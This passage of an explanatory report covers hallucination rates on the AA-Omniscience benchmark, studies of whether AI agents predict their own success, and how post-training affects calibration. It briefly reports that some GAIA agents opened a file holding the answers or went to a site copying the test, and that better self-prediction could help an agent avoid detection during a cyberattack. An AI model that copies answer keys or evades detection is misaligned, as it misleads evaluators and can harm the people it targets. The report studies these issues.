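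Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so this evidence comes mainly from open ones. In *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), Artificial Analysis says that accuracy correlates closely with model size, and suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy may mean it is much larger than its competitors.

Gemini 3 Pro is also the clearest example of a model that combines high accuracy with frequent guessing. Released two days after the benchmark, it answered 54% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it still ranked first, with an index of 13, because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader on that measure.

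### From the hallucination rate to the share of wrong answers

An 88% hallucination rate doesn't mean that 88% of a model's answers are wrong, although *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it that way. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't have been right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 88%. The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

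For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 0.46 × 0.88, or about 40%. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempted, ignoring partially correct answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
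| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of these models and often abstained, but it knew few of the answers, and more than half of those it gave were wrong. When Gemini 3 Pro answered one of these questions, its answer was more likely to be correct.

### Less guessing in 2026

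Google's next model improved mainly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16 on the original test, slightly higher than its first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33. The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

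Subtracting the index from accuracy gives the percentage of all questions a model got wrong, which fell from 40% to 22%. If the new model had achieved this by declining questions at random, it would also have lost 45% of its right answers, and its accuracy would have dropped to about 31%. Its accuracy actually dropped by only one point, so the new model must have been better at recognizing likely errors, or have learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld.

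In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy but trailed other leading models on hallucination. Its index was 20, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, 2026). The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models later fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

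In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as before. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% on the new version therefore doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 51% on the old one.

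The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% accuracy and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, because those wrong answers make up 12 of the 21 percentage points it doesn't get right.

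Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, gets 12% of the questions wrong, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. The drop comes partly from greater knowledge and partly from less guessing. If Fable 5.2 guessed as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, it would get about 18% wrong. Greater knowledge accounts for between half and three-quarters of the drop, depending on which change is counted first. This estimate is rough because the two models took different versions of the test.

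### Similar capability, very different rates

On version 1.1, the lowest hallucination rates among leading models are about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. OpenAI's newest models are at the high end, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

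The same model can guess more or less often depending on its effort setting, which is why reports about Carbon seem to disagree. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, says that Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon, while the results page shows both at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers Carbon at high effort, where its rate was 11%.

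To see whether capability explains the spread, we can compare these rates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. But 5% of that index is itself 100% minus the hallucination rate, so a model that guesses less gets a higher score. The last column removes this component and rescales the rest:

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Intelligence Index | Without the hallucination component |
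|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 62 | 63 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | 57 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 59 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 60 | 58 |

GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon are about equally capable by this measure, but Sol's hallucination rate is five times as high. Guessing must therefore depend on something besides capability, and the developers' training choices are a likely cause.

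When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest. A year later, Google's models have the lowest rates among the leading models, and Anthropic's best models have rates close to OpenAI's.

### What the hallucination rate doesn't measure

A perfectly calibrated model can still have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question and assigns 70% confidence to each answer. Its best strategy is to answer everything, because each answer scores 0.4 points on average and abstaining scores zero. On 100 questions, it would typically get 70 right and 30 wrong. Its calibration error would be zero and its index 40, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained.

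The rate treats a wrong answer the same whether the model was 51% or 99% confident, so it can't show how well calibrated the model is at different confidence levels. The prompt also doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, so one model might answer whenever it is more than 50% confident and another only above 90%. The second would have a lower rate even if both had the same knowledge and were equally well calibrated. Such a difference in caution could explain part of the gap between Google's and OpenAI's models.

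Learning new facts can even raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30, for a rate of 40%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on. It still gets 20 questions wrong, but that is now 20 of the 30 it doesn't get right, so its rate rises to 67%. The rate would fall if the model instead learned the answers it had been getting wrong. Higher accuracy can therefore make a model look more prone to guessing on this benchmark, whereas on *Humanity's Last Exam* it can make an overconfident model look better calibrated.

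A model can also lower its rate by declining questions it could have answered. Suppose it gets 50 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10, for a rate of 80%. If it then declines a random half of the questions it used to attempt, it gets 25 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 55. Its rate falls to 27%, although it is no better at recognizing its errors. Its accuracy halves, and its index drops from 10 to 5.

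A very small model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate on the original test, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate is more impressive because the model also led the benchmark when Artificial Analysis tested it in October, which it couldn't have done by declining most of the questions.

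## Agents that predict their own success

A chatbot that guesses wrongly gives its user one false answer, but an agent acts over many steps using other software, so wrongly expecting to succeed can lead it to change the wrong booking or delete a file. Two studies tested whether agents can predict their own success or recognize it afterward, and both found that more capable models are often no better at identifying the tasks they fail.

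### What the reliability score contains

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, calculations and file reading, and 26 from τ-bench, in which they serve simulated airline customers and update a database of bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

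The overall score is the average of three parts:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency measures how similar repeated attempts are in outcome, actions and cost. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that handles the same refund request correctly in three of five attempts scores 0.04. One that gets the same result every time scores 1, even if it always fails. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidences. Robustness is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

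They found that accuracy rose steadily over about two years, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The figures come from the study's online dashboard, where Princeton University's *Benchmark* page covers GAIA, and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover the customer-service tasks:

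| | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Reliability started closer to a perfect score than accuracy did, so their raw gains aren't directly comparable. On GAIA, accuracy closed 57% of its gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 32%. On τ-bench, accuracy closed 74% and reliability a little over 60%. By this measure, reliability lagged clearly on GAIA but only slightly on τ-bench.

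But much of the gain in reliability may come from higher accuracy. Nearly all of the rise on τ-bench is due to predictability, which is based on the Brier score, and an overconfident agent's Brier score improves when it is right more often. An agent that always stated 90% confidence would have a predictability of 0.35 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's, almost the same as the real figures of 0.38 and 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but predictability depends on it.

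### Repeated attempts and reworded requests

GPT-5.5 had lower outcome consistency on GAIA (0.60) than Claude 3 Haiku (0.84), partly because an agent that nearly always fails gets consistent results. Claude 3 Haiku's score equals that of the most accurate agent on GAIA. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.83. Its published τ-bench figures fit three attempts per task, not five, with all three attempts having the same outcome on 21 of the 26 tasks.

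Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so some of the variation must have come from something other than random sampling, such as tiny rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

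Most agents coped well with failed tool calls, but rewording the request had a less predictable effect. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with typos and abbreviations but the same information. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA and Claude 3 Haiku kept only 66%, but both kept all of their accuracy on τ-bench. A reworded airline request in τ-bench still leads to a small set of valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps can compound the mistake.

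### Better calibration without better discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, Claude models in particular. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Adding GPT-5.2, from December 2025, whose customer-service results are in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows the difference. The dashboard reports calibration as 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), and the table converts it back:

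| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA ECE | GAIA AUROC | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench ECE | τ-bench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5's calibration error is much lower than Claude 3 Haiku's on both benchmarks, but its AUROC on GAIA is only slightly higher, and is lower than GPT-5.2's. Across the whole group, more accurate agents also tend to have lower calibration error but not higher AUROC. In Princeton University's GAIA results, the five least accurate agents have an average ECE of 0.44 and the five most accurate 0.16, but their average AUROCs are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.70. The most accurate agent, which got 79.2% of the tasks right, has an AUROC of only 0.57.

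Some of the improvement in calibration comes from the same arithmetic effect that lowers calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam*. If the three models in the table were overconfident in every bin on τ-bench, their average confidence was 88%, 88% and 91%. In that case, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration. Four agents got between 30% and 35% of the GAIA tasks right, but GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.19, while the other three had ECEs of 0.34 to 0.40. GPT-5.2's average confidence on GAIA was at most about 52%, so it stated lower confidence on tasks that were hard for it.

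The gain in discrimination on τ-bench is less certain than it appears in the table. GPT-5.5's accuracy corresponds to 16 failures in 78 attempts, some of them on the same task, so its AUROC could change noticeably if a few ratings were different. The dashboard's AUROCs may also be too low if they leave out ties, as the paper's formula does. According to a caption in the paper, most agents' confidence on τ-bench is no better than random for choosing which results to withhold, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 do modestly better. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72.

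Rabanser and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between the benchmarks. On τ-bench, the agent has a limited set of possible actions and may be able to tell from the simulated customer's replies whether it has done the right thing. A GAIA agent that has found a wrong figure on a website may get no sign that the figure is wrong.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The original airline test had 50 tasks, of which 24 had problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. When Rabanser and colleagues left these out, measured calibration improved for almost every agent. In an earlier edition of the dashboard, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, an accuracy of 51.6%, an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62. For the 26 remaining tasks, Princeton University's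 *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 67.7%, an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.75.

As on *Humanity's Last Exam*, faulty answer keys had made overconfidence look worse than it was. The remaining tasks may also be easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer keys.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit that found that the answers were in a file the agents could open, and that in many cases agents went straight to a website with a copy of the test. The researchers blocked both routes before producing the final results. An agent that has copied the right answer has good reason to be confident in it, so leaks like these can improve measured calibration as well as accuracy.

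### Predicting success before and during a task

Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence after the work was done, when an agent might already have issued a wrong refund. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked for it before the work began. They first showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The models attempted the tasks separately. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before predicting whether it could.

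Every model was overconfident, although the prompt warned them that failing a task they had expected to solve would be a very serious mistake. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs than less capable ones, but most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

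Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent predicts its own success better once it has started a task and seen how difficult it is. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

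All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended below its starting value. Several of them improved again when asked to reflect on the finished work. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call.

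Errors can build up over many steps, so an agent often has reason to become less confident as it works. The Sonnet models seem to have treated effort and partial progress as evidence of success, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and some did worse. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models did better, but mostly on questions with short answers. An agent fixing software has to predict whether its fix will pass tests it may not have seen, and reconsidering its own reasoning may help less with that.

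### When failure costs money

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model could see its earlier decisions and results, and the researchers urged it in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so that half of all contracts were within the model's ability.

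Because half the contracts are solvable,

average profit per contract = ½ × (A − B),

where A is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and B is the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract. Perfect predictions would earn 50 cents. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart accepts the same share of each and earns nothing, however cautious it is. But a model that ranks the contracts well also earns nothing if it is so overconfident that it accepts them all.

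GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started out overconfident too, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time. Its profit rose even though its AUROC didn't improve and its predictions became only somewhat less optimistic. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mostly by declining more often. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

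No model completely overcame its overconfidence. Even after failing about half the contracts in their records, the models predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions were consistent with their predictions. Each model accepted a contract when its estimate was above a fairly stable cutoff and declined otherwise. The models were also risk-averse, accepting a $1 bet only at better than even odds, which partly offset their inflated estimates.

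Barkan and colleagues built the series of contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original set had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They left out the tasks in between, where success is probably hardest to predict, so the contracts may have been unusually easy to sort into successes and failures.

Both studies cover a narrow range of tasks. Barkan and colleagues tested only programming, and Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results. A different scaffold might check the agent's work more often and produce a different pattern of failures. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither study covers models released after May 2026.

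All the confidence figures also come from models that researchers had asked to assess themselves. Rabanser and colleagues told agents to consider any errors or ambiguities first, and Barkan and colleagues told the SWE-bench agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success. Agents in ordinary use rarely get such instructions. Users could also estimate confidence from the agreement among repeated attempts, which needs only the model's output, though Rabanser and colleagues defend self-assessment as the only method available to typical users of commercial models. They already had the repeated attempts, so a comparison of the two methods would have been useful. Running every task several times is expensive, however, and may be unsafe if the agent is changing real data.

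### Go on, check or hand over

An agent that is about to act has to decide about one particular task, and its average success rate on other tasks is only a starting point. Suppose a success is worth G and a failure costs L. With a probability p of success, going on is worthwhile if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $4, the agent should go on only when its chance of success is above 80%.

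Two hypothetical agents would each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. The first states 70% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but 70% is below the cutoff, so it declines every task and earns nothing. The second, also perfectly calibrated, states 95% on 60 tasks, of which it would complete 57, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it would complete 13. It attempts only the 60 tasks and earns 57 − 3 × 4 = $45.

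Discrimination also helps when a person can check some of the work. A reviewer with time for 40 tasks would check the 40 that the second agent was least confident about and find 27 of its 30 failures. With the first agent, the reviewer would have to choose tasks at random and would find 12 failures on average.

Calibration still matters for setting the cutoff. If the second agent stated 99% and 85% instead, it would attempt all 100 tasks and lose $50. But an operator who kept a record of past results could raise the cutoff to 90% and get the $45 back. No cutoff would help the first agent, so stagnant discrimination is the more serious problem for unsupervised agents. The Sonnet models' growing confidence on SWE-bench tasks they were failing is especially unhelpful, because an agent should stop and hand those tasks over.

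Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should count it as reliable behavior when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and abstains or passes the case to a person. τ-bench instead compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that recognizes its limits and stops halfway normally gets the same score as one that confidently issues the wrong refund.

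Better predictions would also make some agents more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that knows which steps it would fail could avoid those steps. They expect current models' overconfidence to limit this risk, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

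## Pretrained models and what later training does to calibration

Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict text, and the resulting base model often gives well-calibrated probabilities. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or agent, tends to make it more accurate but also more overconfident.

A much-cited pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on the same part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The plots compare the probability the model gave each option, A to D, with how often options at that probability were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

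An error of 0.074 may sound small, but it is about what a model would get if it were certain of every answer. According to the same report, GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the English MMLU questions correctly. If it had put 100% on one option each time, that option would have been wrong 14.5% of the time, and each of the other three would have been right about 4.8% of the time despite a probability of zero. The ECE over all four options would then be

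¼ × 0.145 + ¾ × 0.048 = 0.072.

GPT-4's accuracy on the part of MMLU used for the plots may have been different, so this is only a rough comparison.

GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

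Kadavath and colleagues had already found good calibration in Anthropic's base models in 2022. They compared four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size in almost all cases. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Keeping only the answers that a model rated as more likely true than false raised accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them. Later studies found the opposite in many assistants and agents.

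However, when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version of the model post-trained on human feedback. It looked badly calibrated, but scaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three question sets. Post-training had apparently inflated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warn, however, that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

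### Why predicting text rewards calibrated probabilities

Pretraining scores each prediction by its log loss, which is −ln q if the model gave a probability of q to the token that came next. Suppose a certain continuation follows a certain kind of text with frequency p. The average loss is then

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. If a model gives 70% to something that happens 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model toward 60%.

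A model can be calibrated in this way without having learned many facts. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it gets the lowest loss by assigning each answer a probability equal to its overall success rate. Learning more facts would lower the loss further, but the model can be calibrated both before and after it learns them.

Much of post-training uses other objectives. For example, reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not reward a model for honestly reporting 60% confidence.

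### Calibration over meanings

Log loss applies to tokens, but a user wants to know whether the whole answer is right. "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but begin with different tokens, so good token probabilities don't obviously lead to good confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of when they do.

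One way to measure a model's confidence is to sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group. A model is calibrated over meanings if, on questions where that share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a model gives the wordings of an answer a combined probability of 70%, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by moving some probability away from all of those wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

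How easily the model can adjust depends on whether it can predict its own answers. Because it writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has worded the answer. It therefore needs to estimate, from the question alone, that about 70% of its answers will mean Paris, though it doesn't need to know whether Paris is right. Making this estimate should be easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a mathematics problem that the model solves in many steps, because the result isn't clear until the end.

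The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict this for models post-trained with something other than log loss, or for models that write out a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

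Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models *under*confident on mathematics, which was less expected. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the confidence is only 60%. But if the most common answer is right on nearly every problem, its accuracy is close to 100%. *The Cost of Reasoning*, however, found that written reasoning made agreement between samples better calibrated. That study tested models that read images, and if post-training had already made them overconfident, more variation between their answers would have improved calibration.

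Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters to predict the distribution of a base model's answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three response styles. Where the adapter predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The poor predictions came mostly from the chain-of-thought tests.

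The second test compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses and still minimizes log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse.

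*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, whereas DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Whether post-training harms or improves calibration therefore seems to depend on what it rewards.

### More accurate, but no better calibrated

For base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with less than a billion parameters were very well calibrated. This is one reason capability can improve without calibration improving. A larger model knows more answers, but pretraining has already matched the smaller model's confidence to its lower accuracy, so there is little calibration error left to remove.

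In the settings where models were overconfident, calibration error fell somewhat as accuracy rose, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw little improvement beyond the arithmetic effect of having fewer wrong answers.

Kadavath and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with this. They found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities the models gave to lettered options instead of agreement between free-form answers. They didn't find a noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks either.

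Image classifiers can become more accurate while their calibration gets worse. Their developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the log loss on new images has started to rise, and some of these classifiers become severely overconfident. Developers of language models usually monitor the log loss and stop before it starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why the base models they tested were more consistently calibrated than image classifiers.

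Nakkiran and colleagues' theory is incomplete, since they proved only weaker versions of some of its steps. It also covers agreement between samples, not the confidence a model states in words. Log loss rewards matching the training text, so it can't be expected to produce good calibration where that text is often wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor results on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

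### Entropy calibration in longer texts

The same month, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, reported a much larger problem with base models, using a different meaning of "calibration". They compare

entropy = the average of −log p(text) over texts the model writes

log loss = the average of −log p(text) over texts people wrote,

where p is the model's probability in both cases. The model is calibrated in this sense if the two are equal, meaning that its own writing is as unpredictable to it as human writing is. If the entropy is too high, the text becomes incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive. Whether any statement in the text is true doesn't affect the measure.

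Cao and colleagues gave base models the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs, and had them write up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed about level or fell slightly at later tokens, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. This is probably because small errors accumulate. The model produces an odd word, has to continue from it, and drifts further from the kind of text it learned from.

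To see whether larger models have less of this problem, they fitted the rule

error ∝ Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and b is the scaling exponent. If b is −0.13, a model ten times as large has 10^(−0.13) = 0.74 times the error, or 26% less. The exponents ranged from about 0 to −0.35:

| Models | Type of text | Exponent | Error of a model ten times as large | Growth needed to cut the error by 90% |
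|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | Articles and stories | About 0 | About the same | No realistic amount |
| Llama 2 and Pythia | Code | −0.2 | 37% lower | 100,000 times |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Articles and stories | −0.13 | 26% lower | 50 million times |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Code | −0.35 | 55% lower | 720 times |

The last column extends the trend far beyond the models tested, so it mainly illustrates how slow the improvement is.

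Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are the cause. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token ranked i-th is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of this happening changes with the number of training tokens m as

m^(1/α − 1).

They measured an α of 1.5 for code, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For the stories, α was 1.11, which gives an exponent closer to zero, −0.10, because more training data keeps adding new rare words. These predictions are close to the results for the newer models, but three collections of text are too few to confirm the theory. The theory also describes the effect of more training data, while the experiments compared models of different sizes.

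Nakkiran and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they mostly concern answers of a few words, where errors have little chance to build up.

Post-training reduced the excess entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Lowering the temperature involves a similar tradeoff. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can in principle correct its entropy without raising its log loss. But their procedure would need a separate predictor for every position in the text and every possible next token, so it isn't practical.

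### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

A chat assistant differs from a base model in its post-training and in its use of a chat template, which adds markers showing which text came from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the two separately on MMLU questions. Averaged over six open models, the ECE was 0.062 for the base versions, 0.193 for the post-trained versions without the template, and 0.220 with it. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase, and the template caused about a sixth of it.

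The table compares the base models with the post-trained ones in their usual chat format. The last column gives the error a model would have if it were certain of every answer:

| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Chat accuracy | Chat ECE | Chat error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 79% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
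| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 73% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Post-training raised the calibration error of all six models, even though it also made them more accurate, which alone should have reduced any overconfidence. The larger chat models have lower calibration errors than the smaller ones, but mostly because they are right more often. At both sizes, Llama's error is a little over half of what it would be if the model were always certain, and Gemma's is about equal to that figure. The paper describes a score over all four options, but the calibration errors it reports are too large for that and seem to cover only the chosen answer, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

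Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model an MMLU question with an answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They repeated this for all four options of each question. Putting the answer in the assistant's part raised average confidence by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 with stated percentages, and 27 with phrases from "very low" to "very high".

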